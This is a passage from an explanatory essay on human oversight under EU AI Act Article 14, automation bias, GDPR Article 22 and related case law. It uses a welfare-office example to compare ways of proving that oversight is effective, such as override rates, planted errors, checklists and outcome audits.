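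Deployers must also use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the vendor's instructions require caseworkers to read the file before confirming a refusal, the agency must make sure they do, although Article 14 alone would not require it. If the agency has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 26 does not require this notice to describe the oversight, so applicants may not be able to tell from it whether anyone is likely to catch a mistake.

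### Postponed duties and missing standards

The rules for systems like the one in the benefits office were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. An office that already has a system may have longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2030 as the date by which older systems intended for public authorities must comply in any event.

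Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The vendor therefore has no harmonised standard for how a screen should keep a caseworker aware of automation bias.

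The guidelines are unfinished too. The draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the requirements themselves are to follow. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft has no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

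### Over-reliance but not under-reliance

Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much, but not the tendency to reject its good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier find this choice somewhat arbitrary. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and as far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. An opinion of the European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments. The Act's final recitals leave this explanation out, and the legislative history gives no reason for singling out automation bias.

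They suggest that the choice would make sense if lawmakers considered some errors worse than others. On this reading, the law tolerates a person's mistakes as long as they do not shift the power to decide to the machine, so it puts human autonomy above accuracy. The suspicious caseworker would then come closer to what the law requires than the trusting one. She keeps the power to decide, but she gets 870 decisions right instead of 912, so 42 more applicants receive a wrong decision.

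A vendor that fears a fine for encouraging over-reliance might attach a warning to every output. If the warnings lead caseworkers to override correct outputs, the resulting errors harm the agency and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a vendor could instead anticipate how overseers over- and under-correct, and design the system to minimize the expected harm from all errors. That would go beyond what Article 14(4)(b) requires.

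They offer the ranking as a reconstruction, without evidence that lawmakers intended it, and other parts of Article 14 count against it. A caseworker who rejects correct outputs because she underrates the system does not "properly understand" its capacities, as clause (a) requires. If she cancels a benefit someone is entitled to, she creates the kind of risk that oversight is supposed to prevent. A court could therefore treat under-reliance as a failure of oversight, even though Article 14 never mentions it. Vendors, however, will probably pay more attention to over-reliance, which the article does mention.

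### The vendor warns, the agency sets the workload

The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes that psychologists have proposed and find that the provider controls only some of them. The table sorts the main causes.

| Possible cause | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| The design of the screen and how it presents information | Provider |
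| The instructions, including what they explain about the bias | Provider |
| Workload and the complexity of the task | Deployer |
| Training, and whether overseers answer for the results | Deployer |
| The working environment and colleagues | Deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | The overseer, and the deployer through working hours and hiring |

Article 14(4)(b) requires only awareness of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider an unnecessary limit on the available remedies. For example, the vendor might display a warning on every screen while the agency allows 2.4 minutes per file. The caseworker could then be fully aware that she relies on the system too much but have no time to do otherwise. Halving her workload might reduce the bias without making her any more aware of it.

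They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They cite efforts in the United States to reduce racial and gender bias in court as a precedent for doing more. Suggestions from those efforts include reminders built into the software, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that could reveal a pattern over many decisions. These remedies may not transfer well, because automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, not of attitudes towards a group.

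Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to address automation bias. If lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) should address it, at least where the deployer controls its causes. They call this interpretation plausible. An agency could object that Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, and that lawmakers discussed giving deployers more responsibility for oversight but did not put this into Article 14.

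### Systems that only support a decision

None of these duties applies if the system is not high-risk, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise count as such. The provider can claim an exemption if its system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
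- prepares for an assessment

The provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt and registers it, without needing an authority's prior agreement. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still determine the outcome if people rely on the system too much. Once the system is exempt, Article 14 no longer requires the provider to address this overreliance.

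The European Commission's draft guidelines would close part of the gap by interpreting the exemptions from high-risk classification narrowly. A system that gives a case handler references to the relevant law may be exempt as preparatory, but one that recommends a decision in a specific case is not. A chatbot that tells the case handler an applicant's age may be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision. A system that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal.

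A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health or economic situation. The system in the benefits office would probably be ineligible both for this reason and because it recommends decisions.

The vendor could not avoid the rules by citing the caseworker's involvement either. According to the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. It can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by requiring a person to take part. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, concludes that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption".

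Popescu (2026), in *The EU’s New “High-Risk AI” Rulebook*, infers from the draft that a system may be high-risk if staff systematically rely on its scores or flags, even though a person formally makes the decision. This fits the Commission's view that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. But classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines before anyone uses it. One office's reliance on the system would be evidence against the provider's claim to an exemption, but it might not be decisive.

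The exemption for detecting deviations leaves more room for over-reliance than the others. Suppose the caseworker decides all 1,000 applications alone and gets 800 right. A program then flags 100 of her decisions as deviating from earlier ones, and 40 of the flagged decisions are wrong. If she reverses only those 40, the office gets 840 right. If she reverses all 100, it gets 780 right, 20 fewer than without the program.

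The draft requires her to conduct a "meaningful and comprehensive" review and to reconsider what she took into account the first time. But because the program is exempt, Articles 14 and 26 do not require the vendor to warn her about automation bias or the agency to train her. The authorities can later reclassify the program and fine a vendor that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier would also require providers to address automation bias in the self-assessment.

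### When a decision is still "automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A welfare agency might rely on such a law, or it might argue that Article 22 does not apply because a caseworker takes part, though it is unclear how much the caseworker would have to do for Article 22 not to apply.

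The Court of Justice considered a related question in 2023 in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced the score and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that this can be true even if the person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise.

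The EU's data protection authorities had earlier suggested, in a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act is not enough:

1. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer arranges its oversight.
2. After SCHUFA, Article 22 of the GDPR depends on the whole process, including how far the final decision rests on the automated output.
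3. An overseer may have the training, the authority and the warnings that the AI Act requires, and still base her decision decisively on the output.
4. So a decision can satisfy the AI Act and still be an automated decision under Article 22.

The argument seems sound, but it does not settle when an overseer relies too strongly on an output. The trusting caseworker lets 952 of the 1,000 decisions stand, but an overseer who made no mistakes would still let 900 stand, so a high rate of agreement alone cannot show that the decisions were automated. If a court looked only at that rate, people who rightly trusted a very good system would seem to contribute least. The court would also need to know how the caseworker reached her decisions and whether evidence in the file could have changed her mind.

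In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued rulings about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app after its software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the employees' part was little more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. A welfare agency whose caseworkers sign every decision could face the same difficulty.

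The GDPR also divides responsibility differently from the AI Act. The agency is the "controller", responsible for how it uses applicants' data, while a vendor that only supplies the software usually has no say in how the data is used. Buying a system that complies with Article 14 would therefore not relieve the agency of its own duties under Article 22.

In its 2025 paper on oversight, the EDPS lists several common but flawed assumptions, including the belief that there is no automated decision-making if a person supervises the system. The EDPS says the paper is not a legal interpretation, but its definitions are stricter than the wording of Article 14. Oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness.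 The inattentive caseworker would fail both tests despite having every means of oversight that Article 14 requires.

### British and Californian wording

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act also relaxes the restriction on automated decisions, generally allowing organisations to take significant ones if they provide safeguards, including ways to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover a disability claim that depends on brain scans.

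California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making describe more precisely what a person has to do. They apply to businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. They would not cover a public welfare office. Human involvement exempts a decision from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

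If the same conditions applied in the benefits office, the inattentive caseworker would fail them because she analyses nothing. The suspicious caseworker would meet them, even though the office gets fewer decisions right with her than without her. Like the British test, the Californian one separates human decisions from automated ones without assessing whether the human decisions are good.

### The trust each text assumes

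The European Commission claims on its *AI Act* web page that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This is the public's trust, and it rests on rules and their enforcement.

Article 14 refers to the overseer's reliance on the system instead of trust in it. The warning against "over-relying" implies a right amount of reliance, as in theories of calibrated trust. "Automatically relying" is a separate fault, closer to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. A caseworker could follow the system exactly as often as its accuracy justified without ever thinking about its outputs.

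Whether Article 22 of the GDPR or its British replacement applies depends on how much the overseer contributes to the decision, regardless of her attitude or her reason for following the output. An applicant can invoke Article 22 even against a system that deserves trust. A caseworker who trusts the system can still meet the Californian test if she checks its work, weighs the output against other information and could decide differently.

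## How effective oversight could be proved

An applicant who suspects that nobody properly checked her refusal may have only a letter with the caseworker's signature as evidence. The agency may have to convince a regulator or a court that its caseworkers do more than sign. Neither can look up how much checking is enough because, as Vicente and Matute point out, current legislation does not define specific criteria for adequate human supervision.

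### Proving automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a provider that breaches this requirement risks a substantial fine. Laux and Ruschemeier note that inner states such as awareness can be proved in court, as intent is in criminal cases, but they focus mainly on evidence of the bias itself. Awareness is meant to reduce the bias, so if the bias still occurs, that could be evidence that the provider's measures failed.

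One bad decision will rarely show that an overseer is biased, because even an unbiased overseer misses errors. Bias is a pattern over many decisions, in which the overseer decides differently because she has seen the system's output.

An investigator could look for that pattern by re-enacting the office's work. The investigator would give some caseworkers a set of files with the system's outputs and others the same files without them, then compare their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such experiments to be too slow and expensive for most legal disputes. A standardised test might be cheaper, but it is uncertain whether psychologists will develop one that courts can use. The Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations, is not an encouraging precedent. Psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, and automation bias mainly involves attention rather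 than association.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider expert testimony more practical. A psychologist would review the conditions in which the caseworker worked, including the time stamps on her decisions and what she had been told about automation bias. The psychologist might first ask, as Gaube and colleagues do, whether the overseer was able to detect the relevant cues at all. If the log shows that she confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes, she spent an average of 15 seconds on each, too little to read a file of a dozen pages. Other time stamps are harder to interpret. A caseworker may have a file open for 20 minutes because she went to lunch, and one minute may be enough if the applicant's income is clearly over the limit.

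They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. It is easier to prove that an arrangement is prone to the bias. A workload of 2.4 minutes per file suggests this, but not that the bias affected a particular applicant. A detailed log may show that the caseworker confirmed the applicant's refusal without opening the payslip that contradicted it. We still wouldn't know whether the caseworker trusted the system or was short of time, so a vendor accused of encouraging over-reliance could blame the agency's workload.

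The result may also depend on who has to produce the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. In the Amsterdam case, the court ruled against Uber because the company had not shown that its employees had any real influence. An applicant who had to prove that an agency's employees had no real influence would be in a much weaker position, especially if she complained after the agency had deleted its logs, which it only has to keep for six months.

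Courts may not give all experts equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union relies heavily on the parties for its facts. In past cases with a lot of scientific uncertainty, it has considered the experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A vendor's psychologist might therefore persuade it less than a university researcher.

### Who decides what counts as an error

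Nobody can show that an overseer wrongly followed an output without knowing what the right output was. Langer and colleagues, who apply signal detection theory to oversight, discuss a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier use to explain the legal problem. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview sets its own standard of fairness, under which the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three of the women and four of the men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the ratio is

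0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

This ratio is below 0.80, so the list is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer that uses the system may still judge the process fair from the same figures. That would be a reasonable argument with so few applicants, because inviting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men had applied, the same rates would be very hard to explain by chance.

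A court might not adopt either view. EU non-discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer who has to protect fundamental rights must consider that law and need not follow the provider's ratio. If she approved 20 lists like this one, the provider would count 20 missed errors and the employer might count none.

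Court decisions have no independent ground truth, because only another legal procedure can establish whether they were correct. The benefits office has a milder version of the problem. If a tribunal overturns a refusal, the office can treat that decision as the right answer, but it has no such answer for refusals that nobody appeals.

Some errors are easier to agree on. If the system reads a monthly income of 900 euros as 9,000, the vendor, the agency and the court will all call it a mistake. If an agency tested its caseworkers only on errors like this, it could easily score the results but would learn nothing about whether the caseworkers notice unfair treatment, even though oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy.

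### Why override rates mislead

The agency can count overrides without determining who was right, and its log already contains the figures. The table gives these figures for the suspicious caseworker, the trusting caseworker, and a third who overrides as many outputs as the trusting one but picks them at random.

| Caseworker | Override rate | Errors caught, of 100 | Right outputs overturned, of 900 | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
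|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 15 per cent | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Trusting | 4.8 per cent | 30 | 18 | 912 |
| Random | 4.8 per cent | About 5 | About 43 | About 862 |

A manager might take the suspicious caseworker's higher rate as a sign of more thorough oversight, or see no difference between the trusting caseworker and the random one, who catches almost nothing. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that overrides can be falsely reassuring, because they show that people can disagree with an algorithm but not that they do so at the right times.

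If the agency knows how often the system errs, it can learn a little more from the number of overrides. If the system makes 100 errors, a caseworker who overrides nothing has caught none of them, one who overrides 48 outputs has caught at most 48, and one who overrides 150 has overturned at least 50 correct outputs.

Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If an update reduced the system's errors from 100 to 10 in 1,000 and the trusting caseworker worked exactly as before, her overrides would fall from 48 to about 23, and her manager might think she had become complacent.

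### Planted errors

An agency can measure detection more directly by placing outputs it knows to be wrong among a caseworker's files and counting how many she catches. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) includes detecting and overriding wrong outputs among possible measures of effectiveness. Anthropic ran a test of this kind by hiding a dangerous command among permission requests.

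Small tests give imprecise results. If the caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Someone who catches only half of all errors would still catch 12 or more out of 20 about one time in four. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent, and the agency can be fairly confident that she catches more than half of errors like those in the test.

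The larger test, with 200 planted errors, would take ten weeks if the agency added 20 to each week's 1,000 files. Planting them all in one week would raise the share of wrong outputs from 10 to 25 per cent, which might make the caseworker more suspicious than usual. The agency could instead test ten caseworkers with 20 errors each. This would give a reasonable estimate for the office as a whole, but the average could hide a caseworker who catches almost none of the errors.

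Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Suppose the caseworker catches 90 per cent of misread incomes but only 20 per cent of cases in which the system mistook a lodger for a partner. If the agency plants only misread incomes, because they are easy to make up, she will score about 90 per cent. If four fifths of the system's real errors involve lodgers, she actually catches

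0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34,

or 34 per cent. The agency could reuse real errors that came to light through appeals, but these would leave out the kinds of error that applicants do not recognise or contest.

Caseworkers who know they are being tested with planted errors may read more carefully during the test, so an agency that tests them only once a year could overestimate their usual performance. If it planted errors all year round, the extra care might last too, and applicants would benefit. The agency would also have to keep planted errors from reaching real applicants, for instance by using fictitious files.

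A score based only on planted errors rewards suspicion, since a caseworker who rejected every output would catch all of them. The agency therefore has to include outputs it knows are correct and count how many of them the caseworker overturns. In a test with 20 wrong outputs and 180 correct ones, we would expect the suspicious caseworker to catch 12 errors and overturn 18 correct outputs, and the trusting caseworker to catch 6 and overturn about 4. The suspicious caseworker would catch twice as many errors, but she would overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones.

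False alarms matter so much because right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. If a caseworker's false-alarm rate rises by one percentage point, the office loses 9 right decisions in 1,000, and her detection rate would have to rise by nine points to make up for it. The European Parliament seems to have seen this danger. Laux describes an amendment to the AI Act that it proposed in 2023, under which people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase risks or harm performance. Article 14 as adopted contains no such rule, so an agency that tested only for missed errors could claim to follow its wording.

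### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers disagree about what evidence the law should demand, and when. The proposals below serve different definitions of effective oversight.

| Proposal | What an organisation would have to show | Definition it serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before deployment | Tests suggest that the planned oversight will work | Expected results | Studies and delay before anyone uses the system |
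| State-of-research clause | Its measures reflect current research on how people work with AI | Mainly capacity | Constant updating, and disputes about what the research supports |
| Checklist of working conditions | Overseers have enough time, training and authority | Capacity | Little money, but a high risk of false assurance |
| Outcome audit | Past decisions were better with the overseer than without | Actual results | Expert review of old files, after any harm has occurred |

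Green bases his case for evidence before deployment on his survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others emphasise the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He found that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and concluded that the policies help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm algorithms do. Keeping a person in the loop is nonetheless quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

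Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the justification was approved. An agency could no longer defend an inaccurate system by promising that caseworkers would correct its errors, unless it had tested whether they do.

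Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, then testing the practitioners who will do the job. The early experiments are cheaper, but their results may not apply to practitioners. In the mammography experiment, for instance, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones did. Because practitioners may behave differently after a year on the job than in a test, and the system itself may change, Green also wants agencies to monitor overrides once the system is in use. As the example of the random caseworker shows, such monitoring is useful only if someone checks whether the overrides were right.

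Laux and Ruschemeier propose a state-of-research clause for the harmonised standards that will accompany the AI Act. It would require providers, and ideally deployers too, to keep up with research on how people work with AI and adjust their measures accordingly. The clause would cover every relevant cognitive bias, so a provider could not ignore algorithm aversion on the grounds that Article 14 mentions only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would have preferred to put the clause in the Act itself, but they thought an amendment was unlikely, and the standards could still be changed. The EU has since amended the Act, and most of the standards are still unfinished.

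Clauses of this kind are common in regulatory law and would let the standard change as knowledge does. They work less well when the research is unsettled. Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. A vendor that displays explanations could cite the experiment in which marks on brain scans helped doctors, and an applicant's lawyer could cite the one in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased system. The court would have to decide which experiment was more like a caseworker's reading of benefit claims.

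Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" under such a clause. A vendor or agency that ran such tests would have evidence of results as well as capacity. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what a checklist might contain. An auditor could confirm that the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust outputs too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The checklist could also cover how long she may work without a break or which skills she needs, and there is no obvious point at which it would be complete. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human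 oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends similar conditions, including sufficient time for review and stable, healthy and fair working conditions.

The inattentive caseworker, who no longer opens the files, would satisfy every item on the checklist. A checklist is more useful for finding arrangements that cannot work. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the caseworker has 2.4 minutes, the auditor can reject the arrangement without running an experiment. Passing this check shows only that the caseworker has enough time to read the file.

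Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Tests need people trained in research methods, which small companies may not be able to afford, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them after an update or a change of staff. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

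To find out whether a caseworker improved on the system, an outcome audit needs to re-examine only the files she overrode, since all the other decisions would have been the same without her. If all errors count equally, she increased the number of correct decisions if more than half of her overrides were right. The auditor would find that 30 of the trusting caseworker's 48 overrides were right, compared with 60 of the suspicious caseworker's 150 and about 5 of the random caseworker's 48. These counts establish whether each caseworker improved on the system in that batch, but they are weaker evidence about future batches. For 30 out of 48, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 76 per cent, so the trusting caseworker's long-run share of right overrides could still be slightly below half.

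Finding the errors that the trusting caseworker missed takes more work. She let 952 decisions stand, of which 70 were wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about 15 of those errors, from which the auditor could conclude only that she had missed between about 40 and 115. His own mistakes would distort the figure further. If he reviewed all 952 decisions and judged 95 per cent of them correctly, he would report about 111 errors instead of 70, because he would mark about 44 correct decisions as wrong.

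Auditors, whom Laux calls "second-degree" overseers, can fail for the same reasons as caseworkers, but they can compare many files instead of handling them one at a time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which making physicians assess cases independently did not improve their oversight. The results suggest that malfunctions may be hard for physicians to detect, and the paper suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find them because they can monitor many cases at once. A caseworker who sees two refused seasonal workers in a week may notice nothing unusual, but an auditor with a year's files could see that the system refuses nearly all seasonal workers.
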